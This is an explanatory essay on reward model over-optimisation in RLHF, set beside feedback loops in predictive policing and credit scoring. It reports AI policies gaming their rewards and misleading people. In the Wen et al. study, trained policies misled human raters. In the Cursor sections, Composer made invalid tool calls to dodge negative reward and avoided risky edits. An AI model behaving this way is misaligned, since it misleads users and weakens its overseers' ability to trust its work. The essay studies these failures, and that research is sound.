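Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

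Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where the logarithm is natural and a score of zero is the starting model's average. The constant α sets how fast quality improves with distance, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data, as in the length example. They note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

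If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the true score is 2.6 at d = 5 (25 nats). It peaks at 3.1 near d = 10.3 (about 106 nats), falls to 2.0 by d = 20, and returns to zero near d = 28 (about 786 nats), where the model is no better than it was before training. The reward model's own score typically keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no sign of the peak.

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so it is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from about d = 10 to d = 20 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so a developer could optimise further against them before quality fell. More training data also helped, though less predictably. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion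 parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but surprisingly, both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far from the initial policy, but at any given distance the true score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

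Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more strongly than it supports this exact equation.

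Some flawed scores can be optimised harder without making answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set does no systematic harm.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that a reward model's errors do by far the most damage when they are among the best answers. If the model reverses the order of the top few per cent, results can look acceptable at small KL and then collapse as optimisation continues. For a lender that only approves or refuses, the harmful errors are near the cut-off. Confusing its best applicants with its second best does no harm, because it approves both. A reward model could therefore be as accurate overall as a credit score and still be much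 less safe to optimise.

### Newer experiments

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, but researchers still find the pattern in newer ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In one run on medical questions, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240. The training score kept rising, to 72 per cent, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In an experiment on science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

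Wang and colleagues found that the gold score plateaued instead of falling. Their policies were small, at 1 to 2 billion parameters, and their gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the improvement in the proxy score had no matching improvement in the gold score. In one run this share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600, while the gold score stopped improving around step 370. They attribute the lack of a collapse to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell further after its peak, but still only slightly. With a penalty, over-optimisation may therefore waste training without causing a visible failure, and a developer could easily miss it.

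An average gold score can also hide specific faults. Wang and colleagues built one reward model on Qwen and another on Llama, two families of open language models, and matched them so that each predicted 79.8 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. They then asked policies trained against each reward model about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. The Qwen-trained policies invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. The Llama-trained policies invented far less, but they left 67 or 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

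Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama model to the appearance of diligence. Both were also poor at penalising answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave such answers higher scores, and they did not become more common during training. Optimisation thus amplified the errors that raised the score, but not this one.

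The matched accuracies are a reason for caution about validating reward models the way lenders validate credit scores. A lender can learn a lot by testing its formula on past borrowers, because future applicants will probably resemble them. A reward model's accuracy on past answers is weaker evidence, because training will change the answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. They consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained policies against them.

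Collecting more comparisons in advance helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain. The limit grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If comparisons are the bottleneck, going from a thousand to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted very well, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm did about as well.

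They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Their proof also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without any information about which answers are good. Iterated RLHF breaks this assumption, because earlier preferences shape the answers that each new round compares. The limit therefore doesn't rule out larger gains from retraining.

### Four rounds of retraining

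Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what retraining would achieve. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, four rounds raise the score from 3.1 to 7.4. Each round covers only a quarter of the distance, so the policy stays close to the answers its current reward model was trained on. Going from one round to two adds 2.1 points, and going from two to four adds another 2.1. Retraining does nothing about the ordinary noise that makes scores overstate quality. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and left testing this to later work.

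Wolf and colleagues carried out the first systematic experiment on over-optimisation across rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their gold model had 7 billion, and their reward models had 70 million or, in some experiments, 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

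After a single round, the gold score dropped sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each time kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two models' scores as well as the averages, and found that the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

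The experiment compared training each reward model only on the latest preference comparisons, on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, and on everything collected so far. Pooling everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, although training the reward model takes more compute each round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds took less compute but worked no better than using the latest one, at least with 70 million parameters. With 160 million, some combinations did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

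The success of pooling old and new comparisons is a difference from policing. The gold model judged every comparison by the same standard, whichever policy had written the answers, so the old comparisons were still valid. Adding them gave the reward model judgments on a wider range of answers, whereas adding more unfiltered patrol records gives a police department more of the same distortion.

The starting policy had the clearest effect on recovery. Restarting from the original model in each round was the most robust. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Its outputs had also become more alike, so later training had less variety to learn from. Starting between the old and new policies improved scores steadily on average, but runs that had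 over-optimised badly did not recover.

This result is compatible with the prediction of Gao and colleagues, whose formula lets distance accumulate from one round to the next. Their calculation splits a fixed distance into short stretches, each of which can end before its peak. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round with a weak KL penalty, and the policy had often passed the peak before they introduced the new reward model. Continuing from the latest policy might work well for a developer who stops each round before the peak.

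Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried something like this with current models. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research, with a stronger Claude model standing in for the human expert. The reward model was another copy of the model being trained. In one set of experiments, they had the expert score 100 answers every 50 steps and updated the reward model once the expert's scores fell. They added these checks because they had found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

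How the reward model was updated mattered a lot. When Ye and Benton rewrote only its instructions, the policy achieved at most about 35 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the expert's scores directly. Rewriting a shared scoring rubric more than once added little. When they fine-tuned the reward model on the expert's full written judgements, the policy achieved all of the improvement in both tasks, with a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much less robust. This is good evidence that repeated correction can work in models people use today, provided the expert's judgement is sound.

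Wolf and colleagues also explain why retraining is not guaranteed to work. They describe iterated RLHF as strategic classification, in which the things a model scores change in response to the scoring, much as borrowers responded to FICO. Repeated retraining provably converges under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data it is then applied to. Policy optimisation generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. Even a loop that converges may settle on a wrong result. In the urn model, sending every patrol to one area is stable because nothing recorded afterwards would change the allocation.

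### What the repair relied on

These experiments support the optimist's view that a developer can repair much of a reward model's error by retraining. But the gold model could label new answers in every round, and its labels were correct by definition. Most institutions have no such supply of correct labels. Lenders have to wait for defaults, and police have even less to check their predictions against. Real annotators disagree and can be misled, and these experiments don't show that retraining on their mistakes would bring a policy closer to what people want. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that such experiments give only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the reward model approaches the size of the gold model.

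An AI developer's clearest advantage is that, if it saved the original weights, it can restore them exactly, leaving no trace of the faulty reward model in the policy. Wolf and colleagues relied on this in their most robust method. They could also run the same training repeatedly to compare designs, which no city can do with a year of policing. A police department could restart its forecasts with records from before it bought the software, but earlier patrol decisions shaped those records too. Deleting the data would not undo the arrests, and a person whose record is later sealed by a court may already have lost a job over it. Similarly, correcting a lending formula today does little for a borrower who needed a loan three years ago.

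Restoring the weights repairs the model but does not help people who acted on its bad answers in the meantime. This matters more when a company trains on live users, as Cursor has done with its coding assistant. Restarting also discards anything useful the policy learned, and Wolf and colleagues note that repeated restarts limit how far a policy can improve.

The developer also has to know that something went wrong and which saved version predates the problem. Ye and Benton could check this by querying their expert model, and one of their methods used most of its expert judgements to track over-optimisation and choose between reward models. Such checks become less reliable if the policy adapts to them, and penalising detected failures can teach a policy to conceal them.

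## Who produces the labels and what can check them

Filtering a record and retraining on fresh comparisons both depend on correct labels. Whether anything can show that a label is wrong matters more than whether a person wrote it. One common argument, that AI training is a special case because it lacks the human labels institutions had, is partly wrong about policing, lending and AI training. Police departments write the labels that guide their own patrols, a loan repayment is an event rather than anyone's judgement, and AI companies still pay people to compare answers.

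### Police records

An officer chooses an offence category for each crime report, and a supervisor approves the choice. Departments often judge their commanders by the resulting figures, so the people who write the labels have an interest in which labels they use.

In the 1990s the New York police built CompStat, a management system that held commanders to account for crime statistics. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that more than a hundred retired captains and higher-ranking officers told two criminologists that pressure for annual crime reductions had led some supervisors and precinct commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. But officers had to keep arrests and summonses high, and some planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas. An audit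 commissioned by the department later confirmed the manipulation of crime statistics.

Practices like these corrupt reported incidents as well as discovered ones. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, and commanders in the first talk half the victims out of reporting them. The record will show 50 burglaries in the first area and 100 in the second, and police who rely on a forecast from that record will send too few patrols to the first. Ensign and colleagues' filter would not correct this error, because it only removes incidents that officers discovered.

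To see whether such records could reach forecasting software, Richardson and colleagues examined 13 jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under official scrutiny for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the software. Chicago had fed such data directly into its system. Maricopa County in Arizona disclosed too little about its systems for a proper assessment. Richardson and colleagues did not measure how far the data changed any forecast. They also chose the 13 because of their records of misconduct, so we can't infer much about other departments from the proportion.

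Legal action in New York and Baltimore forced changes in police conduct. Richardson and colleagues point out that such reforms paid little or no attention to the records left by earlier misconduct. Forecasting software could still use those records. They quote PredPol's Brantingham, who thinks departments should work hard to detect and correct biases in police data instead of rejecting the data outright. Richardson and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably separate good records from bad when several kinds of manipulation overlap. Whether anyone can do so depends largely on whether someone outside the department has information about the same events.

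A recent dispute in Washington, D.C. shows how hard it is to settle such questions without that information. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, accused the city's police chief of undermining the accuracy of crime data. Police1, a police news site, reported that commanders had told the committee about shootings without injuries that became "endangerment with a firearm" instead of assault with a dangerous weapon, which kept them out of public crime databases. Newsday reported that a separate investigation by the US Attorney's office covered nearly 6,000 police reports. It also found significant misclassification, though the Associated Press (2025) noted that neither investigation found grounds for criminal charges. The committee's Democratic staff replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025)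 that crime in the city had fallen significantly since 2023. Both claims could be true, since a department can downgrade some offences while crime falls.

*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, July 2026) explains why errors could go unnoticed. Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol chain of command checked whether each offence category matched the officer's written account. The department disbanded the unit and never replaced it. The inspectors examined controls and did not test the accuracy of past figures, so they do not estimate how many crimes the police misclassified.

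They recommended a new unit that would also compare incident reports with emergency calls, which a different city agency handles. The police agreed to restore independent review but declined to include the call data, the only source in the plan that they don't write themselves. Police can still influence the call data, though. In August 2025, a police supervisor wrongly believed that three burglary calls were about one event and told the dispatch office to log them under a single number. A dispatcher questioned this, which exposed the mistake.

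### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of a system if its information doesn't pass through that system. Washington's old review unit was only partly independent because it relied on officers' own accounts. It could catch an officer who described a robbery and filed it as a theft, but it couldn't find a victim whom the police had sent away.

Victimisation surveys bypass the police by asking a sample of households which crimes they suffered, including those they never reported. Lum and Isaac's survey data on drug use served the same purpose for Oakland. Respondents forget some crimes, and a national survey usually reaches too few people in any one neighbourhood to guide patrols there. But even a quite inaccurate survey can be a useful check on police records if its errors have different causes. If recorded burglary falls by 40 per cent while the survey estimate hardly moves,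 forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference unless the rate of forgetting also changed sharply.

The scoring formula doesn't determine whether a borrower repays, but the lender's terms can affect it. Suppose a borrower can spare $350 a month and wants $10,000 over three years. At 10 per cent interest, the monthly payment is about $323, which the borrower can afford. If a lender charges 30 per cent because the borrower has a low score, the payment rises to about $425, which the borrower can't afford. The default then appears to confirm the low score, although the interest rate caused the default. A lender can reduce this problem by comparing borrowers who had similar terms, or by varying the terms at random.

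Lending labels are more trustworthy than policing labels partly because less human judgement goes into them. A crime record depends on what an officer decides to write, whereas a missed payment is recorded mostly according to whether the money arrived.

### The labels in AI training

Paid annotators' comparisons are now only one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining signals about whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. One signal in an update that year came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight each signal gets.

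Labels can also come from a model judge, a language model that grades the policy's answers. Developers often give the judge a rubric so that it can mark each criterion separately. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics extend training to tasks without a single correct answer but make it depend heavily on the judge's quality, though the paper's subtitle claims that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Rubrics can be the same for every prompt or specific to each one, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) surveys both kinds, including methods that generate the rubric automatically. With those methods, one model can write the criteria and another can apply them, with people involved only at an earlier stage.

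Automatic tests can also supply the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company trains its coding model on problems made from real software projects. An agent removes a feature from a project that already has a large set of tests, and the policy earns its reward if it rebuilds the feature and the tests pass. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. Although a model creates the task, the tests existed beforehand, and a good explanation from the policy can't change whether they pass.

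Anthropic has also said that its Claude models use a written constitution to rank possible responses for training. Outsiders can't easily tell what share of the labels at any large company comes from people. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, concluded that Anthropic's summaries describe its training data only at a high level. OpenAI lists its kinds of reward without giving quantities, and Cursor counts synthetic tasks but not human judgements. These documents show that models supply many of the tasks and some of the labels, but not that human labels have mostly disappeared.

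### When raters are misled

Human raters may not be an independent check on a policy, because they usually have little time and the policy's own answer is often the most convenient source of information about whether that answer is right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this lets a policy learn to fool people. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One version was trained against a reward model built for this task, and another against a general one built from public votes on chatbot answers. In the programming task, a second model of similar size received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

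People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers, hired online, had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

After training, the raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. The raters also became worse at telling right from wrong:

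| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained reading models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a rater tried.

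For some time people cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found serious problems. The reading experiment had cut the passages to about 480 tokens during training, which by their estimate left the policy without enough information to answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage.

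Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer policy model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed around 50 in the original. When they went back to giving the models only part of the story but kept their other changes, the policy learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Some of the original result therefore came from the older model or its prompts. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either.

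The criticism is convincing on its main point, that the experiment gives little reason to think a well-built pipeline would produce such misleading answers in the reading task. The question is more open for programming, because Chandna and colleagues found that training had cut off roughly 30 per cent of the problem descriptions but did not rerun the experiment. They did not repeat the human study for either task. The raters did make mistakes, and in the reading task they had the passage in front of them.

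The flaw also shows why independent information matters. The reward model's only information about the story came from the policy's argument, so it couldn't score a true answer above a false one that sounded equally good. Once the reward model had the story as input, a correct answer had some advantage.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern with other tests. RLHF increased the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including vague claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, between about 4 and 10 per cent. Satisfaction is a poor check on misleading language, because someone who has been misled has no reason to be dissatisfied.

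### Errors of model judges

A model judge can read a long passage in seconds and doesn't get tired. If it is given the source material, it might catch errors that a hurried person would miss. But its mistakes are often systematic. For example, if a rubric gives a mark for citing a relevant study and the judge can't look studies up, the policy can earn that mark every time by inventing a study with a plausible title.

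Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If all three are wrong about the same answers, the vote is still right only 80 per cent of the time. Combining Wang and colleagues' two reward models might have helped with invented facts, where their weaknesses differed. It probably wouldn't have helped with answers that went along with a user's mistake, which both models scored too leniently.

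Having a person review the judge's verdicts may not help much either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked without them. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Language models also scored significantly higher when evaluated against the assisted labels. A developer who uses reviewed labels as the standard could therefore mistake the model's influence on the reviewers for an improvement in the model.

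Washington's reviewers had a similar problem because they could only read what officers had written. A person who starts from a model's suggested label is less likely to find an error than one who starts from the original material.

### Tasks with a checkable result

Programming and mathematics have the closest equivalent to loan repayment. A program's output is right or wrong regardless of any claims in the policy's response. In one respect this check is better than repayment, because a developer can also run programs that the reward model would have rejected.

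When Wen and colleagues trained on full correctness instead of the weaker rewards, their models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which is reasonable evidence that better labels can fix the problem. The weaker reward for programs used only the two easiest tests, a poor substitute for the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. But it closely resembled the judgment of human raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward but only 0.49 with true correctness. Replacing the automatic reward with hurried human raters would therefore have made little difference for these programs.

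Tests can also miss shortcuts. Cursor's model sometimes found leftovers of the deleted feature instead of rebuilding it. It once worked out the format of an old cache file to recover a missing function signature, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct software it needed. The tests could not distinguish this from honest work because they checked only the finished program. Cursor found the workarounds with agentic monitoring tools that examined what the model had done. To keep the check independent, a developer has to hold some tests back from training and look at how the policy got its result.

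### Tasks that experts can judge

There may be no test to run on a legal summary or a research plan, but experts can often agree if they have enough time. The reading task in Wen and colleagues' study is similar. An average reader needs roughly a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so raters with three minutes could not have read it all. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers.

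Although raters can be misled, developers don't need this much care for every label. They could have experts check a random sample to estimate how often the cheaper labels are wrong. A sample of 400 gives the error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the full set has 10,000 labels or 10 million. The sample should be random because a policy may have learned to make its worst answers look fine. Ye and Benton's experiments suggest that expert judgements can also retrain the reward model economically, although their expert was itself an AI model.

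According to OpenAI's account of its 2025 update, automatic evaluations and user trials looked good before the release, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later decided that the testers had noticed something important. The testers had not specifically identified the excessive agreeableness that caused the trouble, and we know of their doubts because the company looked back after a failure. Judging how reliable expert impressions are would require a record of all such warnings, including false alarms.

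Developers could also check labels against delayed outcomes, such as whether a piece of code is still in use months later or whether a prediction came true. The case for this rests largely on the analogy with loan repayment, and it has the same weaknesses. People act on only some of the advice they receive, and acting on it can change the result. For example, a user who sells a house on a model's advice will never learn what would have happened if they had kept it.

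Assisted evaluation uses models to help people judge difficult answers, for example by writing test cases or pointing out possible errors. Wen and colleagues consider this promising but note that most studies have not tried it on subtle, misleading mistakes. The kind of help probably matters a great deal. If the assistant reports that a program fails on an empty list, the rater can run the program to check. A report that the program is simply wrong gives the rater only a second opinion to weigh, and the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that people's labels will shift towards what they see.

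Of the practices institutions use, the independent audit carries over best to tasks of this kind. An auditor with enough time goes back to the original material and can estimate the error in a set of labels, but this process is too slow to score every answer during training.

### Aims with no agreed measure

Helpfulness is partly checkable. One can check whether a user's program ran or whether a form reached the right office, but people reasonably differ on other matters, such as how blunt to be with someone who has written a bad novel. Honesty is also partly checkable. A fact-checker can establish whether a statement is true, but that doesn't settle whether it was honest, because an honest speaker can be mistaken and a true statement can mislead.

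An obvious independent check on a model's honesty would be to examine its internal activity instead of its words. Researchers do this with probes, small classifiers that try to detect from a model's activations whether it is doing something wrong. An earlier probe scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing scores 50, at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. A probe that detects deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss misleading answers that arise unintentionally during training.

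Where raters disagree because they want different things, even perfectly honest labels leave a problem. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of only 0.41 points. Under the training objective that Liu and colleagues describe, the ideal policy gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and τ is 0.05, the trained policy gives A about 3,300 times as often as B. A modest majority among raters has turned into near-unanimity in the product.

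A developer can ask a different group of people, which would show whether the 60 per cent depended on who was in the first group. This check is useful and corresponds to a properly sampled survey. But Lum and Isaac could compare Oakland's arrests with estimated drug use because people in each neighbourhood either used drugs or did not. There is no such fact about how blunt the model should be with the novelist, so a second survey could show only that other people have other preferences.

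## How fast errors build up and how fast they are fixed

An accurate check on the labels can still come too late. The claim that policing and lending loops were slow and AI training is fast conflates three speeds: how often new data enter the system, how quickly harm accumulates, and how long people take to notice a problem and act.

Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a month and its formula wrongly refuses 50 of them. If the error stays the same size, the harm depends on how long the formula is used and hardly at all on how often new data arrive. The formula wrongly refuses 600 people in one year and 6,000 in ten. Now suppose a language model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 replies, and each round of retraining doubles the rate. After ten rounds, about one reply in ten is bad in this way. The time between rounds matters a great deal here, because ten rounds could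 take ten years or two days.

### PredPol in Los Angeles

PredPol took in new incidents and issued forecasts every day. The Los Angeles police used it from 2011 until 2020, long enough for about 3,300 daily forecasts, but they were much slower to assess whether it worked. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reports that the department's inspector general reviewed the program in March 2019 and found the data inadequate for judging its effect. Records of "dosage", the time officers spent in the forecast areas, were too vague.

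The review was fairly quick. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, asked for one in May 2018. The police commissioners requested it that August, and the inspector general reported seven months later, when the department had been using PredPol for nearly eight years.

It is hard to say how quickly any harm built up. If the city's crime records were already skewed, as Oakland's were, the forecasts would have been skewed from the first day, even without feedback. Feedback would have added to the skew more gradually. In the urn model of Oakland by Ensign and colleagues, it took up to 1,000 simulated days for every patrol to be sent to one area. That is nearly three years, which is plenty of time to catch a runaway loop only if the department keeps good records of where its officers go.

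### Old mortgage scores

A person's credit score can change every month because creditors report to the credit bureaus monthly, but the formula behind the score can stay the same for decades.

US lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, so these companies' rules strongly influence which credit score lenders use. Both companies long accepted only "Classic FICO", a set of three models, one for each national credit bureau. VantageScore (2022) dates the models to 1999, 2003 and 2004, and their training data to between 1995 and 2000. VantageScore develops a competing score, so it has an interest in making FICO's look old. But its dates are consistent with a statement by the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2022), that they had required Classic FICO for nearly 20 years.

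Replacing it has taken more than a decade. FHFA and the two companies began considering a change in 2014. In 2018 Congress required a formal process for approving new scores, and in 2022 FHFA approved two, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* page, updated in October 2026, the agency had planned to introduce the new requirements in late 2025 but withdrew that date in January 2025 after feedback from the industry. Some lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 from April 2026, and all approved lenders could from 9 September. Lenders still can't use FICO 10T for loans they sell to either company, and Classic FICO has no retirement date.

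It is too early to say how much lenders will use the new score. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 per cent of the conventional applications created in its underwriting software in September 2026 included a VantageScore 4.0 score. Inman's *NAR praises FHFA move on VantageScore 4.0 credit scoring* (2026), citing VantageScore, puts the share at about 9 per cent for mortgages that the two companies securitised between May and August. The figures are compatible because they cover different months and applications come before securitised loans. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many buyers with small deposits, will accept both new scores from January 2027. When it set that date, no lender had publicly committed to using them for FHA loans, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*.

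Classic FICO's faults were easier to find than to fix, because a whole industry had built its systems around the score. FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) already listed several faults that newer models had addressed. Classic FICO counted debts in collection against people who had since paid them, gave medical debt more weight than the newer models did, and left out rent payments. But companies told FHFA they would need at least 12 to 24 months to switch. Mortgage insurers, for example, would have to rebuild pricing models and file new rates with the insurance regulator in every state.

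The delay may have reduced overall accuracy only slightly. FHFA's tests showed only marginal benefits from the newer scores available in 2017, partly because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have underwriting software that predicts defaults better than any credit score alone. Fannie Mae's software did not use the score in its risk assessment. But both companies used scores to set prices and minimum requirements, and VantageScore gives the usual minimum as 620. A borrower whose score was 615 because of a medical debt she had already paid could miss out on a loan, even if the software's predictions were good on average. An error like this harms particular people at a steady rate, so the total harm grows for as long as the formula stays in use.

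The slow process had some benefits. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans, so lenders and investors could test the model on ten years of results before relying on it. Developers who retrain a model several times a day have no comparable way to test for effects that take years to appear.

### Live training at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. Cursor releases a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it. It turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so more than thirty could fit in a week.

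Short rounds also keep the data a fair sample of the model's current behaviour, because the model that generated the data is almost the same as the one in training. Cursor collects new data before the model changes much, so it mostly avoids having to reweight the data. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. But there is a limit to how short the rounds can be, because the reward signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of data.

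Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are modest, and both measures are close to the user behaviour that Cursor rewards, so they are not a very independent test of quality.

Live training also produced two reward hacks. Composer often calls tools while working on a task, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

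Cursor initially left Composer's broken calls out of the training data, which created a version of the selective labels problem. A lender chooses whom to refuse, but here the policy itself learned to keep its likely failures out of the record. Suppose Composer attempts 100 difficult tasks and fails at 70. Training makes those 70 attempts less likely. If Composer instead makes a broken call on each of those 70 tasks, training does nothing to discourage the calls, so they can become more common. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as failures.

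In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so any single example could look sensible. But nothing in the reward function ever made asking less attractive than editing, and without a correction the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

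Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and are less forgiving. Jackson and colleagues write that "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", which the company can use to improve its training.

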